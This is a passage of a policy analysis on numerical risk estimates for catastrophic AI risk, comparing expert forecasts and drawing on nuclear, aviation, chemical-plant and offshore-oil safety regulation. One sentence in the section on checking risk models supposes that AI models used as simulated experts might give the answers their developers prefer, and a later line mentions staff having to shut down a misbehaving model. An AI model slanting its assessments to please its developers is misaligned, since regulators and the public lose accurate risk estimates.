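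Multiplying bands makes them wider. If the capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the chance that misuse causes harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the result is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. That is precise enough to rank this risk above one of about 1 in 10 million. But if the legal limit were 1 in 10,000, the assessors couldn't say whether the system met it unless the regulator had specified which end of the band to use.

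### How to check a risk model

The Open Problems report, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants didn't agree on how to tell whether an AI risk model is right. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, and the model is needed before one happens.

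Murray and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Analysts can vary each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attackers barely affects the total, an error in that number matters little. But a risk model can pass this check and still be wrong. Controlled trials seem more promising because they test the experts' predictions against observed results rather than more opinions. Researchers could give some novice hackers access to an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare the difference in their performance with what the experts predicted for that step. But Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial with the most capable state hackers, and confirming each step separately wouldn't show that the analysts had combined them correctly.

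Cybercrime is common enough to allow some checks on a model's total estimate as well. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, part of the model is wrong. However, Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage vary widely between sources and that incident records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents.

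Participants also warned that many risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small share of the ways things could go wrong. Such a model is more useful for rejecting an AI system than for approving one, because the missing scenarios can only add to the total and could push an estimate that is below the limit over it.

Simulated experts create another difficulty, because an AI model would be helping to estimate the danger from AI models. It might share their blind spots, or have learned to give the answers its developers prefer. Workshop participants didn't rule out using simulated experts, partly because so few people know both AI and the relevant field.

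### The forecasting record

Researchers can at least check experts' predictions about AI's capabilities, because the results arrive fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and it scored 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, one of the benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, was 20 percentage points too low.

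Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts over a longer period, 18 months, and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders expected slightly too much. A risk estimate may therefore be right about what criminals could do with a more capable model but years too late about when they will have one.

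Forecasts of harm are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

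The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the speed of progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Todd's results suggest giving less weight to the superforecasters' predictions of how quickly AI will improve. But the results don't show which group is right about catastrophe, since people can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge how societies respond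 to danger.

Some forecasts of harm will be testable soon. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. It will be hard to tell from one year's total how much AI contributed, but comparing forecasts with reported losses over several years would show whether the experts' estimates deserve much weight.

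### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither, so they rely on judgement. People can trust a forecaster's judgement if it has a good record, but a record of predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events.

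Even a long record of forecasting rare events may not show whether a forecaster is accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters, when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, it would take about 300 of these forecasts, with none of the disasters happening, before anyone could be 95% confident that 1% was too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government needs better grounds for restricting people's freedom than a guess that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. Their argument is strong for extinction risk but weaker for ransomware, where analysts can learn from thousands of past attacks. An engineered pandemic falls in between, since there have been many epidemics but very few serious biological attacks.

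One reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Say a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 500. A government that turns it down on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance is lower. It only has to judge whether the chance is above 1 in 500, not estimate it precisely, and for a cheap safeguard the answer may be obvious.

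A rough estimate can also show whether a risk is within a legal limit, if the estimate is far from the limit. The experts' 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 under slow progress, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 2,400 a year, roughly 40 times a limit of 1 in 100,000. The true risk would meet the limit only if the experts' estimate were at least that many times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that nobody knows whether the estimate is that far off.

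Estimates with wide ranges can also help rank risks and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can produce very different figures for total damage and still agree on which safeguard helps most. If one safeguard stops half of all attacks and another stops a tenth, the first is better however many attackers there are. Comparing different dangers is harder, because the errors no longer cancel. SaferAI's results for espionage show how a ranking could depend on the way simulated experts express uncertainty.

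### Pricing a disaster without its probability

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires most insurers that offer terrorism cover to calculate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash site and how long the cloud service is down, so that all the insurers price the same event. An earlier modelled attack on nuclear power plants had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

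The insurers assume that an attack has happened and estimate the damage, not the probability of the attack. This avoids the hardest question but supplies only one factor in a risk model. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that pricing insurance requires data on how often losses occur and how large they are, and that both are missing for AI. It proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply them.

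Terrorism models faced similar doubts. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that when a modelling company put Washington DC in its top risk tier in 2002, the city's insurance regulator complained that such models were inherently unreliable because they relied on too little data about human behaviour. Carpenter and colleagues reply that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, yet a thriving market now exists. But the government pays most of the losses above a certain level, so the market's success doesn't show that insurers can estimate the chance of an extreme attack.

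Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could spread much further than in any of the Treasury's scenarios, but they think the exercise is still worth trying because it costs only $4 million to $7 million a year and many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already know how to price. If the insurers estimated the damage from an AI-driven attack at $100 billion, the regulator could work out how likely the attack would have to be for each safeguard to be worth its cost. It could then ask experts whether the true chance is above or below that figure, which is easier to answer than what the chance is.

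## How numerical targets performed in nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants

Nobody can yet check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk against events. Nuclear engineers can roughly check their estimates of meltdown risk, because they have been calculating them since the 1970s and several reactors have melted down in that time. Aircraft makers and chemical companies have also used numerical targets for decades, and some of their accidents show where the calculations went wrong.

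### What the first reactor study found

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Until then, designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe, and had largely assumed that if a plant could survive that, it could survive anything smaller. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that applied event trees and fault trees to two American plants. The team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks. It estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

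In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and caused a small leak. The operators, misled by their instruments into thinking the reactor held too much water, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

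The study had pointed to this kind of accident, though not this exact one. A utility that took it seriously would have spent less effort on large pipes and more on training operators to handle small leaks. An even plainer warning came in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

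### The American safety goals

The recommendations of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island led the NRC to state how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's 1986 policy set two qualitative goals: people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk, and the risk to society should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity.

Two numerical targets support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first target is 5 in 10 million a year. If about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the second is 2 in a million a year.

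These risks are hard to calculate because the analyst has to model how radiation would escape the building, spread with the weather and harm people nearby. The NRC therefore also uses simpler measures. *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990), a memo recording the commission's decisions, calls a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a very useful benchmark. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a draft revision of the policy, adds a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release of radiation. A plant that just met the second benchmark would also meet the goal for prompt deaths if such a release killed no more than 1 in 20 of the people living within a mile.

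The commission refused to make any of these numbers a condition for a licence. Risk assessment had improved, but according to Chilk the uncertainties were still so large that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements". A licence depended on whether the plant gave the public "adequate protection", which the NRC judged case by case from the plant, its site and the whole body of regulations. The commission also told its staff that they could propose a safety requirement even if nobody could quantify its benefit, and gave human performance as an example of something hard to quantify.

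The nuclear industry had meanwhile set itself a stricter goal of 1 in 100,000 for core damage in new designs. The commission praised the goal and promised not to make it a requirement. That was probably wise, since companies have a reason to set weaker goals if they expect a regulator to enforce them.

Travers argues persuasively that calculation is still worthwhile because it reveals uncertainties that exist whether or not anyone calculates. The draft describes three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is about whether the analysts have represented the plant correctly, including how they treat pumps that fail together. Completeness uncertainty is about what they left out. Better records of pump failures reduce parameter uncertainty but not completeness uncertainty.

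The NRC left sabotage out of its numerical goals from the start because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Much of the danger from AI comes from people who intend harm, so the best-known numerical goals in any industry offer no precedent for regulating that part of the danger.

The numbers have been useful even as mere goals. In the early 1980s, NRC staff often imposed new requirements informally. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes one requirement that made plants start their emergency diesel generators from cold so often that the engines wore out early. Under the procedures that followed, staff first use the safety goals to judge whether a proposed improvement beyond adequate protection would reduce risk enough. Only if it would do they weigh its costs and benefits in full. Measures needed for adequate protection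 are exempt from this test, and plants must adopt them whatever they cost.

### Do the predictions match the meltdowns?

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The main accidents were Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Fuel also partly melted at five other power reactors, mostly in the 1960s, including Fermi 1 near Detroit. The table's last column gives the chance of at least that many meltdowns if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and each meltdown were independent of the others. The reactor-years are approximate.

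| What the analyst counts | Meltdowns | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide since 1990 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 78% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |
| Accidents in the United States since Fermi 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 39% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% |
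| Melted reactors, including partial melting | 10 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.005% |

An analyst could choose almost any of these rows in good faith. Fukushima can count as one accident, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, or as three, because the benchmark applies to each reactor. Starting in 1990 leaves out Chernobyl, whose design Western regulators would not have licensed, but also Three Mile Island, which they did license. Depending on these choices, the industry's record ranges from better than the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 to five times worse.

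The record is harder to reconcile with the lower figures that many plants report. If every reactor had a core-damage rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be only about 1 in 900. Most of the estimates could still be right if a few plants were much more dangerous than the rest. If 95 reactors in 100 had a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the other five had a rate of 1 in 1,000, the average would be about 1 in 17,000, and those five would contribute more than four-fifths of the risk. A regulator would then do better to look for the dangerous reactors than to refine its estimate for the safer ones, and the same could easily be true of AI developers.

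### What the calculations left out at Fukushima

Before 2011, Japanese utilities' risk assessments dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the site for waves of about 6 metres, but the tsunami that then flooded it was about 14 metres high. The water left only one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators working.

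Multiplying the failure rates of backup generators makes them look very reliable as a group, but a flood can disable them all at once, just as one trick can get past two of an AI company's filters. Suppose a plant's calculated chance of a meltdown from internal faults is 1 in a million a year, but a wave high enough to cause one arrives about once in 1,000 years. The real risk is then about 1 in 1,000 a year, and better data on the generators would not reveal it.

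TEPCO's own engineers identified the missing hazard in 2008, when they calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company postponed countermeasures, and Zheng and colleagues blame the delay on a degraded safety culture and the "safety myth" that any plant complying with the rules was absolutely safe.

They also blame Japan's reluctance to make risk assessment part of its regulations, which left plants relying on fixed assumptions that didn't cover extreme natural hazards. A full risk assessment would have required a written estimate of how often a wave might exceed 6 metres, which an outsider could have challenged. Fukushima is therefore a strong reason to distrust incomplete risk totals, but it gives little reason to avoid doing the analysis.

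In 1988 the American regulator, the NRC, required plants to be able to cope with a loss of all alternating-current power, because risk assessments had shown that this was one of the more likely causes of a meltdown. Under Japanese guidance, designers did not have to plan for a long blackout. But the American rule would not have been enough at Fukushima either, since it required most plants to cope for only four or eight hours and Fukushima went without power for days.

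The accident also showed that the American goals leave out serious harms, because they count only deaths among people near the plant. The direct health effects of the radiation were limited, but contamination forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and did enormous economic and social damage. Such an accident would barely affect whether a plant met the goals. A limit on deaths from AI would likewise miss most of the harm from an attack that wrecked a country's banks or power grid but killed few people.

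### Japan's search for a target

Japan has had interim safety goals since 2003 and is now discussing whether to adopt goals formally. Its utilities report core-damage rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year. The usual international benchmark of 1 in 10,000 would therefore require no improvement from them, and Zheng and colleagues, who are researchers rather than regulators, fear that it would create a new safety myth.

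They don't want a uniform target of 1 in a million either. They warn of a "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which utilities adjust their assumptions, perhaps without realising it, until the result meets the target and the study no longer helps find weaknesses. Japan's regulator is poorly placed to prevent this because it mostly comments on the utilities' assessments and doesn't rigorously verify them. The country also has few specialists in the method.

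Under their proposal, the government would set fixed ceilings on the risk to people and on contamination. One interim figure limits the chance of releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137 to 1 in a million a year. Each utility would also set its own target below its latest estimate, so a plant with an estimate of 5 in 100,000 might aim for 1 in 100,000. Every ten years the utility would recalculate its risk and set a new target, and it would have to commit to physical improvements as well as a lower risk figure.

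The ten-year cycle comes from Europe. In France, operators have to compare their old reactors with the safety requirements for the newest ones, which has led them to install equipment for stabilising a molten core. This requirement seems a more reliable incentive than a percentage, because an inspector can see whether the equipment is there.

The Japanese proposal would stop utilities from treating their safety work as finished once they met a generous target. But a utility could still begin with a pessimistic estimate, which would make its next target easier to reach. Requiring physical improvements limits this tactic but doesn't eliminate it, and the regulator would need expertise that Zheng and colleagues say it lacks.

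### The newest American reactor rule

Part 53, the NRC's newest licensing route for reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Companies can still use the older routes. Those that use Part 53 don't have to follow a set list of general design criteria, many of which assume a water-cooled reactor, but they must assess their own design's potential failures and hazards. Risk assessment is central to Part 53, whereas it mostly played a supporting role under the older rules (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

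NRC staff had planned to write the 0.1% goals into the rule, but the commissioners rejected this. Instead, each applicant proposes its own measures of overall risk and the levels it intends to meet, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. NRC (2026) explains in its response to public comments that the 0.1% goals are one acceptable choice. Core damage is another, but it may mean little for some designs, such as molten salt reactors. The final rule also lets companies use systematic methods other than probabilistic risk assessment.

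Some requirements don't depend on a probability. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a radiation dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area, which applies to accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand. For other accidents, a company can't rely entirely on a single engineered feature, human action or procedure. This gives the public some protection if the risk assessment is wrong.

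Commenters objected to this flexibility for different reasons. One member of the public wanted the NRC to set a number. The Union of Concerned Scientists said the vague requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Other commenters pointed out that the NRC had taken years to develop its own measures, and thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent one and get it approved within a single application. They predicted that applicants would fall back on the 0.1% goals. The NRC replied that no single requirement governs whether a plant is "safe enough".

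Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) similarly argues that such measures can contribute to a finding of adequate protection but can't establish it alone. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), published in August, gives guidance on acceptable measures, which should reduce the uncertainty for applicants. More changes may follow, since the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

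The NRC, which has perhaps more experience of risk assessment than any other regulator, still doesn't let a calculated probability decide whether a reactor gets a licence. It now lets companies choose how to measure their risk, which could lead them to choose the measure that makes their design look safest. The NRC has the staff and experience to challenge those choices, but a new AI regulator that gave developers the same freedom would have much less of both.

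### One in a billion in the air

Aviation regulators require that any failure that would probably destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which is about one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided by 100 to get one in a billion for each.

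The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, but the overall rate is easier to check than its parts. Airlines fly about 80 million hours a year, so one system-failure disaster per 10 million hours would mean about eight a year. The actual number has been well below that in recent decades. The standard isn't the only reason, since training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation have also improved. But the industry has clearly met its target, and few others have as much evidence of meeting theirs.

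Besides meeting the numerical target, designers must assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it seems, and ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Less serious failures have looser limits. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people on board, must occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, must occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours.

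Software has no such number, because no feasible amount of testing could establish one. Engineers instead assign each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how rigorously they must develop and check it. The current standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for level A. For example, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Under the standard, meeting a level doesn't imply any particular failure rate.

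An aircraft can therefore have a one-in-a-billion target for hardware failures while its control software has no assigned failure rate. This is more honest than inventing a figure, though it may look inconsistent. But it relies on developers to get the software's requirements right, because even the most careful process will produce what the requirements describe, including any mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

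Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The software was working as Boeing had designed it, taking its reading from one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and classed the failure in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. At that rate, a fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, could experience the failure about once a month. The classification also allowed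 Boeing to rely on one sensor, because the rule against single failures applies only to catastrophes.

The assumption about pilots was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the aircraft's tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. The crews who died also faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and should then have reconsidered the whole analysis.

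Boeing misunderstood how people would behave. Calculating the sensor's failure rate would not have exposed this mistake, because the rate was acceptable for the category Boeing had chosen. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that its staff will notice a misbehaving model and shut it down in time, and every probability it then calculated would depend on that assumption.

A calculation did give a useful warning after the first crash. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of about 45 years. The estimate was probably too low, but even that many crashes was plainly intolerable. The agency had already sent airlines instructions for pilots. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash happened three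 months after the estimate.

### Dutch limits and British advice

For chemical plants, we can compare a country that enforces a number with one that mostly gives advice based on it. In the Netherlands, a decree of 2004 set a binding limit on the risk at any home, school or hospital near a new hazardous site. A hypothetical person who stood there unprotected all year must face less than a 1 in a million chance of being killed by an accident at the site. If the calculated risk is higher, the authorities can't approve the plan. For accidents that could kill many people at once, the Dutch used a guide value, which local authorities could let a site exceed if they justified it.

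In Britain, HSE draws up to three zones around a hazardous site. At many sites, the boundaries are where a person's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of gas, heat or blast falls to 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. HSE advises against a hospital in places where it would accept a small factory. The local council decides and can ignore the advice. The plant's operator has a separate duty to reduce its risks under ALARP.

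Britain and the Netherlands both use 1 in a million, but the British figure is the chance of receiving a dangerous dose, which would injure many people and kill only the most vulnerable, while the Dutch figure is the chance of death. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, warns that even identical numbers can mean different things, because each country's law and history give them a different role. Yet Ale found that land use and levels of risk had ended up very similar in the two countries, and called this surprising.

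The finding suggests that making a number legally binding matters less than people on either side of the debate tend to think. A British council that usually follows expert advice and a Dutch council that has to obey a limit may refuse permission for much the same houses. But the comparison covers only two countries, both crowded, rich and then subject to the same European law on major accidents. Ale also published it within about a year of the Dutch decree, so the results must mostly reflect the earlier, looser policy.

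Neither system coped well with accidents that its calculations hadn't considered. In 2000 a fireworks depot in the Dutch city of Enschede, which was storing more powerful fireworks than its permit allowed, exploded and killed 23 people. In 2005 a huge cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. Nobody died, largely because it happened early on a Sunday morning. HSE's zones around such depots had assumed that the worst accident would be a burning pool of fuel.

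### Seven teams and one plant

A limit also works only if different analysts reach the same answer for the same system. Around 2000, the European research project ASSURANCE tested this by asking seven experienced teams to analyse the same ammonia storage plant independently. Their frequency estimates for some accidents differed by several orders of magnitude. The teams had chosen different failure data and made different assumptions about, for example, how large a leak would be and how soon somebody would stop it.

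A spread that wide can determine where people are allowed to live. Suppose estimates of the annual risk at one house run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. A limit of 1 in a million would rule out the house on the most pessimistic team's estimate and allow it, with a tenfold margin, on the most optimistic team's. A company that could choose its own analysts could easily find a favourable team. These teams were specialists studying a familiar chemical in ordinary tanks and pipes, with decades of industrial accidents to learn from. Estimates of an AI model's part in a biological attack are very unlikely to agree more closely than theirs did.

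Dutch regulators dealt with the problem by prescribing the method. Companies have to use a specified computer program and a manual that fixes the failure rates and most of the assumptions. Two analysts should then get nearly the same answer, and developers know in advance what they may build. But the answer could still be wrong, and a mistake in the manual would affect every site in the country. The Dutch limit applies to the result of a standard calculation. This is a good way to treat landowners alike, but meeting the limit is weaker evidence that the true risk is below 1 in a million.

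### Limits, goals and the work of calculating

Binding numerical limits have worked best where regulators could standardise the calculation, as the Dutch did, or back it up with a rule that holds even if the calculation is wrong, as in aviation. A regulator of frontier AI could also standardise the calculation, but it would have to set fixed figures for the number of attackers and the strength of safeguards, which change much faster than the failure rate of a valve.

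Numbers used as goals have helped regulators decide which improvements are worth demanding. American regulators have used their nuclear goals this way for decades without deciding any licence on those goals alone. A goal has no effect once every company meets it, so someone has to tighten it from time to time, and the companies that have just met it will object.

The risk analysis itself is the part of this approach most likely to have saved lives. It led engineers to examine small leaks, operators' mistakes and blackouts when they had been worrying about large pipe breaks. It is hard to say how many accidents this prevented, because there is no otherwise similar nuclear industry without risk assessment to compare against. The worst failures came from hazards and human reactions that analysts had left out or misjudged, and sometimes from managers who did not act on an accurate estimate. TEPCO,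 for example, had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi three years before the 2011 disaster.

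## How safety cases performed in offshore oil and military aviation

Supporters of safety cases expect them to catch the kind of hazard that risk calculations left out at Fukushima. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s and has also used them for military aircraft. No disaster like the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform has happened in British waters since then, but 14 people died in a military aircraft that had been judged safe in its safety case.

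### Piper Alpha and the 1992 regulations

Before Piper Alpha, the government regulated offshore safety mainly through detailed prescriptive rules. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces these rules to the 1965 sinking of the Sea Gem drilling rig, which killed 13 workers. In 1971 Parliament gave ministers the power to make the rules, but officials did not finish them until 1980, when some of the largest North Sea fields were already producing oil. The rules on controlling wells came last. The Department of Energy, which enforced the rules, also issued production licences, so it had a reason to be lenient with the companies.

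On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started up equipment before other workers had finished maintaining it. A permit system should have prevented this, but it broke down between shifts. Gas escaped and exploded, disabling the fire controls. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into shared pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found that workers had often ignored the permit system. He called the Department of Energy's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

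The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. HSE took over from the Department of Energy, and regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every installation. The operator must show that its management system will keep it within the law, that it has proper arrangements for audits, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Cullen also wanted each operator to show that workers would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape in an emergency. He expected operators to calculate risks where necessary, so the scheme included numerical risk estimates from the start. An operator that doesn't follow the procedures in its own safety case can be prosecuted.

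The ban on running an installation without an accepted safety case took full effect at the end of November 1995. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how the regulator, when dissatisfied, sends the operator formal queries called Issue Notes, ranked by severity. The operator must resolve the most serious kind before HSE will accept the case. If HSE still refuses, it explains why, and the operator can ask HSE's governing body to review the decision.

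By March 1995, HSE had sent 13 queries in the most serious category and 575 in the next. No dispute had reached the governing body. One rig owner couldn't show that the risks to the crew were tolerable and hadn't committed to upgrading the rig. It withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE therefore rarely had to use its power to refuse a safety case, but operators knew it could when they answered its queries.

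### Measuring the regime with risk calculations

HSE's 1995 evaluation included 13 installations whose safety cases gave enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The operators' estimates implied a total of four deaths a year before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. A worker's estimated yearly chance of death on those three was between 2.2 and 3.9 in 1,000 before the work, above HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000. The planned work would bring all three below that limit. If the estimates were roughly right, most of the improvement came where workers were in the most danger.

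However, these figures were estimates by the operators and their contractors, not counts of deaths, and for the lower ones they assumed that they would finish all the planned work. HSE was using the estimates to judge a regime based on demonstrated understanding, though many supporters of that approach distrust such numbers.

HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If an operator assumes that leaks are three times as common as they are, both totals may be too high, but the percentage fall could still be about right. The error from missing a hazard altogether doesn't cancel out. Suppose the 13 installations also faced an unrecognised hazard that would kill four people a year on average. The true risk would then have fallen from 8 deaths a year to 5.19, or by 35% rather than 70%.

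The estimates also look too high for the industry as a whole. The 13 installations employed about 8% of offshore workers, so the same risk across the industry would have meant about 50 deaths a year. That equals a Piper Alpha every three or four years, far worse than the industry's record. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the operators had overestimated the risk. HSE warned against applying the results to the whole industry.

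It is also hard to tell how much the regulations contributed to the improvement. Operators were already modifying the three old platforms, partly for commercial reasons, and the whole industry was reacting to Piper Alpha. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report, which had recommended the regulations.

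The regulator's questions seem to have had a modest direct effect. In a small sample of safety cases, about 10% of formal queries led to tangible improvements, such as engineering changes. Another 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% to supply more information. Some improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. The most expensive changes cost about £8 million.

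HSE suggested that the indirect effect might be as large or larger, because a company that expects experts to examine its safety case has a reason to fix problems before submitting it. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". HSE's suggestion is plausible, but nobody can count the problems that companies fixed because they expected HSE to find them.

By the end of 1995, the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion. HSE's economists had predicted benefits of £2.6 to £4.6 billion over 15 years. They expected more than half of that to come from better management reducing ordinary accidents, and £1.1 billion from a lower risk of another catastrophe like Piper Alpha.

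### Leaks and near misses

Oil and gas leaks are common enough to count, and any could start a fire like the one on Piper Alpha. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp analysed leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They attribute the fall to the commitment of the companies and the regulator.

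The decline in leaks is good news, but it is weak evidence that safety cases caused it. The analysis has no data from before the regulations, so it can't show whether leaks were already falling or whether they fell faster afterwards. It also doesn't include a country without safety cases for comparison. If leaks fell just as quickly there, better equipment might explain the decline.

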